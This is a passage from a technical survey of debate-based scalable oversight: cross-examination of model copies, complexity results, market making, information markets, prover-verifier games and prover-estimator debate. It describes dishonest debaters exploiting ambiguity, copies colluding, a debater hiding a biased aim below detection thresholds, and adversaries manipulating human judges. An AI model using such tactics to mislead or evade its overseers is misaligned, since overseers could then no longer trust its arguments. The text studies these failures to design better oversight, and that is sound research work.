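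Suppose Bob claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. He says there are three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If Alice attacks the second count, Bob says that "between" includes 5, so the two primes are 5 and 7. If she objects that he has counted 5 twice, he says that "between" excludes 5. Neither meaning makes the whole argument sound, but each lets Bob answer the objection Alice is making.

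In general, Bob makes an ambiguous claim X and says that it implies his conclusion Y. In one sense X is true but doesn't imply Y, and in another it implies Y but is false. Philosophers call a similar trick the motte and bailey, in which a speaker makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when criticized.

If only one word is ambiguous, Alice can ask Bob what he means. But in Barnes and colleagues' physics debates, the ambiguities added up quickly. One question concerned an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone, which displaces more water after the air has gone, or the ice and the air together, whose displacement doesn't change. "Displacement" and "weight" each had several reasonable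 meanings too. The honest debater could try to explain the switch between meanings in 250 characters, but this didn't reliably work. The judge also couldn't rule against anyone who spoke ambiguously, because honest debaters inevitably do so as well.

### Questioning copies that cannot communicate

The team's remedy is cross-examination. Barnes and Christiano describe a system that saves a copy of a debater each time the debater makes a statement, so that the opponent can question that copy later. This happens outside the main debate, so it takes none of the judge's time unless the opponent quotes an answer. With language models, the designer can run several copies or, more efficiently, query the same model after deleting the later messages from its context, as *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* explains.

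The copy has to choose a meaning without knowing which part of the argument Alice will attack. She asks it to define "between 5 and 10" using the signs <, > and =. If it answers "above 5 and up to 10", only 7 qualifies, and she attacks the count of two. If it includes 5, she attacks the addition. If Bob later defends himself with the other meaning, she quotes the copy's answer to the judge.

Answering at random doesn't help Bob. If his copies choose randomly between two meanings, at least one meaning comes up half the time or more. Alice can build her attack on that meaning, and if she questions ten copies, the probability that at least one states it is at least 99.9%. Refusing to answer doesn't help much either, because if a copy says a claim is neither true nor false, Alice can quote this when Bob relies on the claim.

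Barnes and colleagues let a debater ask a copy of the opponent the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. This puts honest debaters at a disadvantage if their answers vary slightly. If an honest copy misspeaks 5% of the time, at least one of the ten answers will be bad about 40% of the time. Showing the judge all ten answers would make it easier to tell a slip from a deliberate change of answer.

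Cross-examination leaves the payoff rule unchanged, so a debater who is behind may still want to gamble on a lie, but the risk of contradiction lowers the lie's mean score. In the worked example, Bob's lie lowers his mean score to −0.7. If the risk of contradiction lowered it further, to −0.8, he would do better to be candid. A debater whose candid mean is −1 gains from lying until the lie's mean falls to about −1.6. Cross-examination therefore has to lower a lie's mean score much more to deter a debater who is far behind than one who is slightly behind.

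### From PSPACE to NEXP

In theory, cross-examination lets a debate settle problems in NEXP, whose solutions may be exponentially long, instead of only those in PSPACE. Imagine a map with 2ⁿ countries, too many to list, and a short program that tells whether any two of them share a border. Bob claims that three colours are enough to colour the map so that no neighbours match. Every problem in NEXP can be turned into a question of this kind. The judge can't read a colouring of 2ⁿ countries, but can settle the claim as follows:

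1. Alice picks two neighbouring countries.
2. She asks one copy of Bob for the colour of the first country and another copy for the colour of the second.
3. She shows the judge both answers.
4. The judge runs the program to check that the countries are neighbours. If their colours match, Bob loses.

If a valid colouring exists, Bob's copies can all use the same one, such as the first in alphabetical order, and Alice never finds two neighbours with the same colour. If none exists, Alice, who has unlimited computing power in this argument, can list the colour that Bob's copies give most often for each country. This list is a complete colouring, so two neighbours must share a colour, and Alice finds them. With three colours, the most frequent answer for a country comes up at least a third of the time. If she questions ten copies about each of the two neighbours, the chance that she hears the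 shared colour at least once for each is more than 96%.

The copies must not communicate, because a copy that received both questions could always give two different colours, even if the map had no valid colouring.

This also explains why the limit on ordinary debate doesn't apply. A computer with polynomial memory can work out who wins an ordinary debate. In the colouring game, however, Bob must answer from a plan that covers every country, and a computer that tried all such plans would need exponential memory to store even one.

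Barnes and colleagues illustrate the same mechanism with a long computation whose memory is too large for the judge to read. The halving method fails because Bob can describe the memory at the midpoint only vaguely. Exponentially many readings of his description may fit the first half of the computation, and exponentially many may fit the second, with no reading that fits both, so Alice can't tell which half to challenge. If she can question copies of Bob, their most frequent answers define a complete record of the memory at every moment. That record must contain a wrong step, and she steers the debate to it. If Bob repeats what the record says about that step, the judge sees the error. If he changes a detail, Alice quotes a copy of him from the start of the game that gave the original detail.

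The result is less informative about real models, which can't search exponentially long solutions. According to Barnes and Christiano, if the debaters can compute only in polynomial time, we can trust only conclusions in MA, a class like NP except that the judge may use random checks. A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, which sorts safety proposals by the problems that perfect play could solve, argued that safety arguments about equilibrium strategies don't cover any machine we could build. Another replied that knowing what would happen at the optimum is still useful, just as we trust a learning algorithm more if it provably converges under ideal conditions.

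Cross-examination also helps debaters with limited computing power. In "Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate", Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge reads only that part. The paper proves that the judge's time then depends on the length of one question to a human and only logarithmically on the number of steps, and no longer grows with the memory the computation uses.

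The same work uses copies to debate processes that involve chance, which Irving and colleagues had left open. At each step Alice states only the probability of heads, such as one half, so she can no longer choose the results and report a thousand heads in a row. Each debater then asks a copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1, and they add the two numbers and drop the whole part. The result is truly random as long as one of the numbers is, and the copies can't communicate, so neither can adjust its number to the other's. The step is heads if the result is no larger than Alice's stated probability.

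Human judgment is one of these chance events. In one example, Alice reviews studies on caffeine and learning and has to leave out any with clear flaws. She says there is a three-quarters chance that a human would find a clear flaw in a certain study. If Bob disputes this, human raters judge the study, and Alice wins if close to three quarters of them find a clear flaw.

The number of human judgments needed doesn't grow with the length of the computation, but it is large. The protocol draws 192d² log 100 samples, where d is 150 times a number K that measures how strongly small changes in human answers affect the conclusion. Even if K is 1, that makes about 20 million judgments of a single disputed step. No one could train a model on human verdicts that required this many judgments, though a tighter proof might show that far fewer are enough.

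### Suspects in separate rooms

Complexity theorists had already studied what a judge gains by questioning isolated witnesses. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in 1991 that a judge who runs in polynomial time can check any problem in NEXP by questioning two provers who can't communicate with each other and comparing their answers. The provers may agree on a strategy in advance, and both want the judge to accept.

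Without an opponent's help, the detective has to choose which questions to ask. If a colouring of 2ⁿ countries contains only one pair of neighbours with the same colour, checking a random pair will almost never find it. Babai, Fortnow and Lund solve this by having the provers encode their solution as a polynomial, which spreads one error to many places so that random checks can find it. A debate doesn't need this encoding because Alice has a reason to find the matching pair herself.

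The encoding requires the judge to evaluate every part of the problem at algebraic points that correspond to no real question. A person can't answer a question that is partway between two others, so the proof fails when the judge uses human judgment as an oracle. The proofs for competing debaters still work, but they assume that the debaters really compete and play optimally.

| Who tries to convince the judge | Problems the judge can settle | Still holds if human judgment is an oracle |
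|---|---|---|
| One prover | PSPACE | No |
| Two competing debaters | PSPACE | Yes |
| Two cooperating provers who can't communicate | NEXP | No |
| Two competing debaters who can question copies of each other | NEXP | Yes |

### Two people for each debater

Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so Barnes and colleagues looked for substitutes to use in their experiments. In one, a debater who gets an unexpected answer to a question may take the debate back to the statement the question was about. The opponent commits to an answer, and they replay the debate from there. This requires good faith, since a losing debater could otherwise keep going back to avoid defeat.

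The other substitute uses teams of two. Alice has a partner, Anna, and Bob has a partner, Ben.

1. Anna and Ben leave the room. Alice and Bob debate and write notes about what they mean, which the judge doesn't see.
2. Alice asks about one of Bob's earlier statements. If she suspects that he has fitted his answer to the later debate, she challenges it.
3. Ben reads the debate and the notes only up to that statement and answers the same question.
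4. Anna reads the whole debate and both answers and guesses which one is Ben's. If she is right, her team wins.

If Bob's answer hasn't changed, Ben's should be much the same, and Anna can only guess. If Bob has changed his meaning to suit the situation, the difference between the two answers reveals it. Barnes and colleagues had not tested the method and expected it to need work.

One reader pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so a dishonest team should make a baseless challenge as soon as its chance of convincing the judge falls below 50%, even if a wrong guess loses the debate. This brings back the problem of the losing debater. In the worked example, a baseless challenge would give Bob a better chance than either honesty or the lie. A second reader replied that baseless challenges must have almost no chance of success. Requiring Anna to guess right on five separate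 questions would lower a blind team's chance to about 3%, but would also miss more real evasions.

The first reader also noticed that a challenge passes information. Anna gets to read the whole debate, so a player stuck between two conflicting answers could make a challenge to bring her partner up to date.

The second reader suggested a simpler version, in which Alice asks a yes-or-no question about an earlier round, Bob and Ben answer it, and Alice wins if their answers differ. This removes the need for Anna and for the blind guess. But Alice could ask something so unclear that two honest people might well disagree, such as whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. One objection was that Bob and Ben could agree to always say yes, but Alice could then word her questions so that a "yes" helps her, or the organisers could reverse the question for one of them, chosen at random.

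Yes-or-no answers are easy to compare but reveal less than answers to open questions. In a guessing game where Bob is meant to be thinking of a secret word, he could keep switching to any word that fits his previous answers. Asking both Bob and Ben to name the word would expose him unless he had written it in his notes. But with open questions, someone has to decide whether "dog" and "canine" are the same answer, which is why the original version needed Anna.

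### Rock-paper-scissors with copies

Cross-examination rewards a debater for being consistent with its own copies while staying unpredictable to the opponent, which is also a copy. Barnes and colleagues suspected that the resulting game has no equilibrium and might make training unstable. They illustrated the problem with two teams of two playing rock-paper-scissors. All four players are copies of one another, and teammates must make the same move or lose but can't coordinate secretly.

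If both teammates always play rock, the other team can win by always playing paper. If they each choose at random, they match only a third of the time, and a team that always plays rock wins seven ninths of its games against them and loses one ninth. Always playing rock therefore beats random play, but it loses to always playing paper, which loses to always playing scissors, which loses to always playing rock.

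Whether the game has an equilibrium depends on whether teammates can change strategy together. If only one player can change at a time, a Nash equilibrium always exists, because the game has four players and finitely many moves. For example, if two mismatched teams draw, everybody playing at random is an equilibrium, since a player who switches to rock still matches a random teammate only a third of the time. If teammates can change together, there is no equilibrium. The game is symmetric, so in equilibrium each team would need a strategy that wins at least as often as it loses against every opponent. Suppose a team plays equally often against opponents that always play rock, always play paper and always play scissors. Its wins and losses cancel out when its members match, and it loses whenever they don't. To win as often as it loses, its members must therefore always match. Without secret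 coordination, they can only do that by always playing the same move, which an opponent can beat every time.

The version without an equilibrium applies here, because training one shared network changes all the copies at once. In debate, this creates a risk that liars might cycle through different stories as the team cycles through moves. An honest debater has less need to be unpredictable, because its copies can all answer from the truth. In the colouring game, Bob has a fixed winning strategy whenever a valid colouring exists. Instability is more likely where honesty doesn't reliably win, or early in training, when neither debater is honest.

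Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest and to rule against anyone they caught misleading them. They worried that early in training, such a judge might not reward a model for becoming somewhat less dishonest. A commenter answered that when two dishonest debaters meet, the one who lies more blatantly will usually get caught first, which moves training toward honesty. This depends on how judges treat lies about side issues, since a debater caught in one will argue that it doesn't matter.

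The method also assumes that Alice can predict what Bob's copies will say. Barnes and colleagues justify this by noting that the debaters are copies and so know the same things. One reader objected that two copies arguing opposite sides of a question would focus on different details. The reply was that the copies could share internal activations as well as weights.

### What became of both ideas

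No later scheme seems to have directly built on separate rewards for each step. The closest ones keep two debaters but attach points to particular moves, as "Debate Minus Factored Cognition" does. Barnes and Christiano also introduced a rule that lets a debater give up a small part of its score to choose which claim the next round will cover. They wanted to stop dishonest debaters from returning to the same question forever.

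Researchers kept cross-examination longer, mainly in theoretical work. Barnes and Christiano left it in their 2020 rules because it dealt with ambiguity, but it couldn't deal with arguments too long for either debater to check. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still lists it among the improvements to debate. In that version, a debater may at any point erase the opponent's memory of the debate and ask it to commit to whether a proposition is true.

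Later work has focused on long arguments. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a model trained by debate is safe. That argument requires honesty to be the best strategy even for debaters with realistic computing limits, which the NEXP result doesn't establish. The sketch is written for prover-estimator debate, in which the debaters have different roles, but its argument should also apply to other protocols.

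The meaning of "cross-examination" has also changed. *Debate is efficient with your time* uses the term for a setup in which one debater performs a computation and the other points to a single step for checking. Kenton and colleagues' training game has a critic, but the critic can't question copies of the solver.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study what a debater can still get away with under cross-examination. They use the protocol in which Alice states a probability at every step, and give her a hidden aim. In a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, for example, she might also want to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. She can win honestly and still choose evidence that points towards neglect.

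In the mathematical version, Alice shifts every probability slightly up or down depending on a hidden fact Q. If the shift Δ is below 1/(16d), Bob can't reliably tell it from sampling error, and it hardly changes her chance of winning. Cross-examination doesn't expose the shifts either, because it catches contradictions and Alice's answers are consistent. Over the T steps of the debate, the information that the transcript reveals about Q grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until it reveals Q completely. With K = 1, the largest shift Alice can safely make is about 0.04 percentage points, so a substantial leak would take a computation of several million steps, give or take a constant factor.

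To partly fix this, Holland and colleagues also let Bob challenge the average error over the last W steps. Random errors tend to cancel out over many steps, while a steady bias doesn't, so a longer window exposes smaller biases, down to about 1/(d√W). A window of 256 steps is enough to catch the shift of 0.04 points. In their analysis, an unbiased Alice who is right still wins at least 60% of the time, while an Alice with a detectable bias wins less than 1% of the time. The judge must check the whole window, however. A debater could probably evade the test by reversing the direction of its bias in a fixed pattern. The shifts would then cancel in the average, but a reader who knew the pattern could still recover Q.

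## Schemes with unequal roles: market making, provers and verifiers

Most of the games covered so far give opposing players the same job, which is to win over a judge. A designer can also give each player its own job and reward. One model might predict what a human will come to believe while another looks for arguments that change the prediction. Or one might defend an answer while another estimates how likely the defender's claims are to be true. Such a game doesn't need a winner, and without one, a player that is doing badly has less reason to gamble on a lie.

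### Predicting what the human will end up thinking

Evan Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposed a scheme with two models and a human. For a yes-or-no question it works as follows:

1. The predictor states the probability that the human will say yes once the exchange is over.
2. The adversary writes a text that moves this prediction as far as possible, in either direction.
3. The predictor reads the text and predicts again. The two models go on until the prediction stops changing.
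4. The human reads all the adversary's texts and states a final probability.

If the predictor gives probability p and the human's final probability is p\*, the predictor's penalty is −p\* ln p − (1 − p\*) ln(1 − p), which is smallest when p equals p\*. The adversary's reward is the size of the change in the prediction.

Suppose the question is whether the traveller should choose Bali over Alaska, and the predictor has had little training.

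| What the adversary has just shown | Prediction | Predictor's penalty | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 70% | 1.12 | – |
| The passport will not arrive in time | 5% | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Expedited service takes only two weeks | 80% | 1.47 | 0.75 |
| The trip starts in ten days | 10% | 0.33 | 0.70 |

The adversary now finds nothing that moves the prediction, and the human settles on 10%. Training reduces the predictor's penalties, so after many such questions it should predict about 10% from the start, anticipating that no later argument will overturn the passport problem. The adversary then gains no reward by mentioning the expedited service, because the prediction already accounts for the ten-day fact. After training, the developer discards the adversary, and people ask only the predictor.

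The name comes from an analogy with prediction markets. At a prediction of 70%, a share that pays a dollar if the answer is no costs 30 cents. A trader who knows about the passport problem can buy these shares and reveal the problem, after which each share is worth 95 cents. If the price doesn't move, no trader knows of anything that would move it. A stable prediction should therefore match what the human would think after hearing every relevant argument. Hubinger argues that this takes more arguments into account than a debate, in which the judge hears only the best case for each of two answers.

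Unlike a losing debater, the predictor has no incentive to gamble, because its penalty is a proper scoring rule and it does best by stating what it really expects. The adversary gains from a lie whenever the lie moves the prediction. But it gains again by exposing the lie at the next step, and a predictor that expects the exposure won't react to the lie. Hubinger proposes letting the adversary cross-examine earlier copies of itself to make lies easier to expose.

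The adversary must maximize only its next reward, which Hubinger calls per-step myopia. In the table, it earned 2.10 in total by pushing the prediction down, up and down again. If it had given the whole passport argument at once, the prediction would have gone straight from 70% to 10%, for a reward of 0.60. An adversary that maximized its total reward would therefore choose claims that kept the human changing sides, or reveal information in small pieces. Hubinger proposes that the human, with the predictor's help, check both models for signs of planning ahead. He suspects that this is easier than the corresponding check in debate, where a model has to plan within one debate but must not plan beyond it.

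### Where the predictions settle

The process ends at a belief that no further argument changes, but that belief can be false. Hubinger acknowledges that some false argument may convince people more than any true one, even after they have seen every reply. In an extreme example from a reader of his post, a text persuades the human to run out of the room. The prediction is then stable because the human reads nothing more.

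Another reader imagined an educated person in 1690 asking whether liberal democracy is a good idea. People have argued about this for centuries without settling it, so a predictor trained on questions whose answers settle within a few rounds would have seen nothing similar in training. It might predict what the person would think after some fixed number of rounds, which could depend mostly on their initial views. Hubinger replied that nobody can say in advance how a neural network would generalise to such a question.

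The predictions might also never settle. Suppose seven of ten coins show heads, and the human can look at only one coin at a time. The human estimates the number of heads as the heads seen so far plus half of the unseen coins. If the adversary always revealed every coin, the predictor would predict seven from the start and the adversary would get no reward. The adversary would get more reward by revealing coins only some of the time, because the predictor couldn't predict which coins the human would see, and each revealed coin would change its prediction.

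Hubinger answered that an adversary with this strategy isn't myopic in his sense, because it takes into account how its habits have shaped the predictor. A myopic adversary would treat the current predictor as given and look for the best single move against it. He acknowledged that ordinary training methods don't guarantee a myopic adversary, and that a developer would have to add some constraint that favours one.

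### What the complexity results assume

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger compares schemes by the hardest problems they could settle. A scheme "accesses" a complexity class if a human with polynomial computing time can judge so that an optimal model answers every problem in the class correctly. The human doesn't have to be able to check the answers. By this measure, market making accesses at least EXP, and it accesses R if the texts may contain pointers, which are references to longer texts that the human reads only in part.

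The proofs let the human accept the predictor's answers to smaller questions as evidence. Suppose the human can add only two numbers at a time and wants the sum of 4, 9, 2 and 7. The human listens to just two kinds of argument:

- The sum of a single number is that number.
- The sum of a list is S because the predictor gives S₁ for the first half and S₂ for the second half, and S₁ + S₂ = S.

If the predictor predicts 25 for the whole list but 13 and 9 for its halves, the adversary can move the prediction from 25 to 22. Predictions that no adversary can move must therefore be right for single numbers, then for pairs, and then for all four.

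Hubinger applies the same reasoning to a running computer program. What the program will eventually answer reduces to the same question one step later. Even in a run of exponential length, the step number is short enough to write down, which gives EXP. Pointers remove the limit on how much memory the texts can describe, which gives R.

Readers objected that the predictor starts out wrong, so a human who accepts its mistakes on small questions will give it bad feedback on large ones. If the predictor were right about 99.9% of steps, a chain of a thousand steps would be free of errors only about 37% of the time. Wrong predictions can also support one another. The predictor might give 2 + 5 = 8 as the reason that 8 − 5 = 2, and 8 − 5 = 2 as the reason that 2 + 5 = 8. Hubinger replied that the human can insist on arguments that refer only to smaller questions. That works for arithmetic, but it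 is often unclear which of two questions about ethics or politics is smaller.

Without this trust in the predictor, the adversary would have to show the human every number in the list, and market making would reach only NP. Debate doesn't need this trust, because the opponent checks the half that the judge doesn't look at. One commenter said that debate would also reach R under an equally strong assumption. Hubinger soon found that his proof of EXP also works for amplification, in which a human splits a question into easier ones for the model. Much of the theoretical strength therefore comes from letting the human consult a perfect model, regardless of the players' roles.

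In the forum comment that suggested n-player schemes, Irving also doubted the result for R. He expected it to turn out to be the wrong theorem once practical obstacles, such as the limited data humans can supply, were taken into account, though he had no formal model of these obstacles. He still considered market making an interesting scheme.

### Market making with language models

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested the exchange with language models from three families. One copy of a model gave an answer, its reasoning and a probability. Another copy argued for whatever would shift that probability most, and the first copy revised its answer. The exchange stopped after ten answers, or earlier if the last three probabilities lay within 0.2 of one another. The next table shows the average change in accuracy from the first answer to the last,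 in percentage points.

| Models | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Scruples (everyday dilemmas) | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, common sense | ETHICS, justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, five models | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3, seven models | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.1 | +10.0 |
| Llama 3, four models | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

Accuracy rose in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and test and fell in the other 22. Medium-sized models gained most. Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, for example, improved by 11 to 18 points on every test. OpenAI's two open-weight models lost accuracy on four of the five tests. Gho and colleagues report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate.

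These experiments used only prompts, so neither model learned from a reward. No human took part, and the predictor forecast its own final opinion. The gain was measured against the predictor's first answer, so some of it may come simply from a second look at the question. The experiments therefore show that an adversary's arguments can improve a model's answers at inference time, but not that the game would train an honest predictor.

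### Paying many copies for what they add

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) turns market making into a game with as many players as needed. It starts with a reader who pays for information according to how useful it seems after reading it. Suppose the reader thinks an event has a probability of 10%. A striking claim raises this to 40%, and context that weakens the claim then lowers it to 20%. On a logarithmic score, the claim alone seems worth 0.31 to the reader, while the claim and its context together seem worth 0.04, so a seller who knows both will sell only the claim.

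Their remedy is to delay all rewards until no copy of the model has anything to add. One copy offers a piece of information, another may add to it, and so on. The human then uses all the information to estimate how much each piece improved the decision, and rewards the copy that offered it accordingly. In the example, the human ends at 20%. Judged against that final estimate, the claim that moved the human from 10% to 40% did harm and gets a reward of −0.05, while the context that corrected it gets 0.09. A model that expects this should not offer the misleading claim without the context.

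Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that in equilibrium the first copy offers a piece of information that no later copy can profitably add to, and the others stay silent. Among the pieces that meet this condition, the first copy picks the one that looks most valuable to the human.

The rewards don't add up to zero, so a fixed group of copies could collude to raise their total. The number of copies therefore has to be open-ended. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh expect, but don't prove, that the possibility of a newcomer exposing the group will prevent collusion. In a three-player debate, two debaters who vouch for each other's lie know exactly whom they have to outvote, whereas colluding copies in this scheme would have to worry about players who haven't yet joined.

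Rewarding each copy for its contribution can still suppress the best answer when a misleading argument is easy to make and hard to answer. Suppose that one piece of information correctly shows that option B is better than option A. A second piece takes little effort to produce and seems to refute the first, but it is misleading. The only reply to it takes 100 units of effort, for instance because it requires a great deal of computing. The first copy foresees that defending the truth would take too much effort, so it doesn't offer the first piece.

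### Provers and verifiers

In prover-verifier games, which Anil and colleagues introduced for neural networks in 2021, the player that makes the decision also learns. A prover that can solve a problem sends one message to a verifier that can't, and the verifier accepts or rejects. The verifier is rewarded for being right, while the prover is rewarded when the verifier accepts, even if the claim is false. This should favor true claims because the verifier learns to accept only messages that the prover could not produce for a false one.

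In 2024 Kirchner and colleagues trained language models on this game, mainly to get solutions that people find easier to follow. They used school mathematics problems with known answers. A helpful prover was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a sneaky prover for wrong solutions that convinced it. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, report that during training the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier harder to fool.

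Hammond and Adam-Day also show a weakness in the 2021 game. Its equilibria match reliable ways of checking a claim only if the players' strategies satisfy strict conditions, such as a prover that never acts at random. Without these conditions, the game can have an equilibrium in which the verifier is unreliable. They compare it with six other protocols:

| Protocol | Provers | Verifiers | Messages | Class it can reach in theory |
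|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prover-verifier game of 2021 | 1 | 1 | One message, then a decision | NP |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier | 2, competing | 1 | One round, then a decision | MA |
| Debate | 2, competing | 1 | Many | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof | 1 | 1 | Many | PSPACE |
| The same with two provers | 2, with the same goal | 1 | Many | NEXP |
| Neural interactive proof, zero-knowledge | 1 | 3 | Many | PSPACE |
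| The same with two provers | 2, with the same goal | 3 | Many | NEXP |

In a neural interactive proof, the verifier can ask questions, and it learns from labelled examples which questions to ask. If there are two provers that can't communicate with each other, it can compare their answers. A zero-knowledge protocol keeps the verifier from learning anything except the answer, which might stop people from copying a model by questioning it. The protocol needs two extra verifiers, one that tries to extract more information and another that tries to imitate the conversation without the prover.

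Hammond and Adam-Day tested the protocols without the zero-knowledge requirement on two tasks. In one, the verifier had to tell whether two small networks of about ten points were the same apart from their labels. With a single prover that it could question, the verifier became nearly perfect. It could pick a random point in one network and ask for the matching point in the other. The verifier in the 2021 game could not do this because that game doesn't allow questions. Debate and the protocol with two provers did not help either, apparently because this strategy is harder to learn with several provers.

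In the other task, GPT-4o as the prover tried to convince the verifier, the smaller GPT-4o mini, that a Python program met its specification. Half of the programs contained a subtle bug. Every protocol did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone, and the interactive proofs with one and two provers improved accuracy most, by around 11%. The version with two provers also had the fewest programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts.

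Part of this ranking depended on the training method. Hammond and Adam-Day had trained the models only on conversations in which the verifier guessed right. The verifier already rejected too many programs, and this training made it reject even more. When they replaced some of its guesses with the true answer, the verifier trained alone improved greatly, and debate improved most on the programs that verifiers always got wrong.

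The complexity classes given for interactive proofs, unlike the one for debate, also don't hold when the problem depends on human judgment. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, ask whether a single prover can ever be enough in this case. They want to avoid using a second debater because debate needs two models of equal ability, one of them truthful.

One prover can't be enough for every problem, as Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025. If a conclusion depends on a thousand human judgments and one wrong judgment would reverse it, the verifier has to check all of them. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the conclusion is robust, meaning that it stays the same if at most a small fraction ε of the judgments change. The prover first commits to a list of all the questions and answers, and the verifier then compares a few of them with real human judgments. Falsifying only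 a few answers doesn't change the conclusion, and the verifier will probably catch a prover that falsified many.

The number of judgments needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the fraction of wrong judgments the conclusion can survive. If that fraction is 1%, the verifier would need on the order of a hundred checks, multiplied by a factor that depends on how certain it wants to be. If some questions depend on the answers to earlier ones, the number also grows with the length of these chains, unless the verifier needs protection only against provers with limited computing power. The whole computation has to be fixed in advance, whereas a debater can decide how to break a problem down during the debate.

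### When nobody can find the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* uses an exact counterpart from number theory to explain the obfuscated arguments that defeated honest debaters in OpenAI's physics experiments. A fast test can show that a large number isn't prime without finding its factors, which may be practically impossible to find. RSA encryption relies on this difficulty.

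Suppose x is a 600-digit product of two large primes, and Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers up to the square root of x into ten intervals and claims that none contains a factor. Bob has run a primality test and knows that she is wrong, so exactly one of her ten claims is false, but neither of them can tell which one without factoring x. If Bob guesses, Alice divides the interval he picks into ten again. He has a one in ten chance of guessing right each time, and it takes about 300 rounds to get down to a single number, so his chance of winning is about 1 in 10³⁰⁰.

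Alice has made an easy question hard by dividing it up. Being as strong a debater as Alice doesn't help Bob, because she can't find the flaw any more easily than he can. "Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" avoids the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument. A model that writes code would then have to document every line in enough detail to answer any objection in advance.

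### Estimating how likely each claim is

Prover-estimator debate keeps the step-by-step division, but Bob no longer has to find the error. As the estimator, he only states probabilities, and Alice, the prover, has to show that one of them is wrong.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. The protocol draws yes or no at random with this probability, and Alice gets a small reward if the draw matches her answer.
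2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, including how their errors go together.
4. The protocol draws a set of true and false subclaims from Bob's estimates and works out whether the original claim would hold. Alice gains if Bob's earlier probability was off in the direction she named, and loses if it was off in the other direction.
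5. Alice picks a subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 start again with Bob's probability for it. At the end, human judgment replaces Bob's estimates.

Bob receives the opposite of Alice's reward, so the game is zero-sum. In the example, Bob gives almost no probability to the claim that x is prime, so Alice earns nothing at the start. He then says that exactly one interval contains a factor and that all ten are equally likely, so each of her ten subclaims has a probability of 90%. To gain anything, Alice has to know better than Bob which interval contains the factor. If she picks an interval at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so she earns nothing on average.

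Because the rewards are proportional to the size of Bob's error, a risky lie that lowers Alice's average result isn't worthwhile even if it has a small chance of a very large reward, whereas it can be worthwhile when only winning counts.

An honest Alice needs protection too, because a dishonest Bob can use the same trick. Suppose x is prime. Bob can claim that one of the ten intervals contains a factor, with a 10% probability for each. He is completely wrong about x but only ten percentage points off on each interval, so Alice gains little by pointing to any of them. Prover-estimator debate therefore assumes that a true answer has a ρ-stable argument, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing.

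If two thirds of the published papers support a claim that needs a majority, ρ is 4. To deny the claim, Bob must then misjudge some paper by at least 25 percentage points, and Alice can pick that paper. His error may shrink to a quarter of its size at each level, but the protocol multiplies the rewards by ρ each round. When Alice finally exposes the error, she gains more than she lost in earlier rounds.

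If all of an argument's steps have to hold, ρ equals the number of steps. A long mathematical proof is therefore unstable, and the protocol rejects it even when it is correct, because the protocol can't distinguish a correct proof from an obfuscated one. The proposal is to leave such claims to proof-checking software such as Lean and use debate for evidence that is uncertain but plentiful. Stability matters only for accepting true answers, since an honest Bob can still beat a dishonest Alice on average when an argument is unstable.

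The protocol comes with two theorems. The first is that for every Alice there is a Bob who needs only moderately more computation and whose probabilities she can't, on average, distinguish from the truth. The second concerns Stackelberg equilibria, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob replies as well as he can. If the arguments are stable and Alice can answer all the subclaims, she answers nearly all questions correctly in every such equilibrium. A revision of July 2026 corrected an error in the original definition of stability that had affected the main theorem.

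"Moderately more" applies only if Alice uses few subclaims, because Bob's computation contains a factor of 8^q, where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 512 for three subclaims but over a billion for ten. The proof also constructs Bob using the true answers, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists without giving a way to train one. The guarantees hold on average over many questions, so Alice may still get away with a falsehood on some of them.

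### Making honesty the best strategy against any opponent

In the protocol from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Bob can win by showing that Alice's conclusion is too sensitive to errors in her subclaims. This protocol covers the same class of problems and gives a stronger guarantee.

Bob measures the sensitivity by giving each subclaim a weight. He makes the sum of the weights as small as possible, subject to the rule that any set of errors that would reverse the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. The minimum sum is the fractional block sensitivity. Suppose Alice needs a majority of nine papers and says that six support her. At least two of the six must be wrong for her conclusion to fail, so Bob gives each a weight of ½ and the sum is 3. If she says that only five support her, a single error is enough, so each of the five needs a weight of 1 and the sum is 5. With a limit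 of 4, Bob accepts the first argument and rejects the second.

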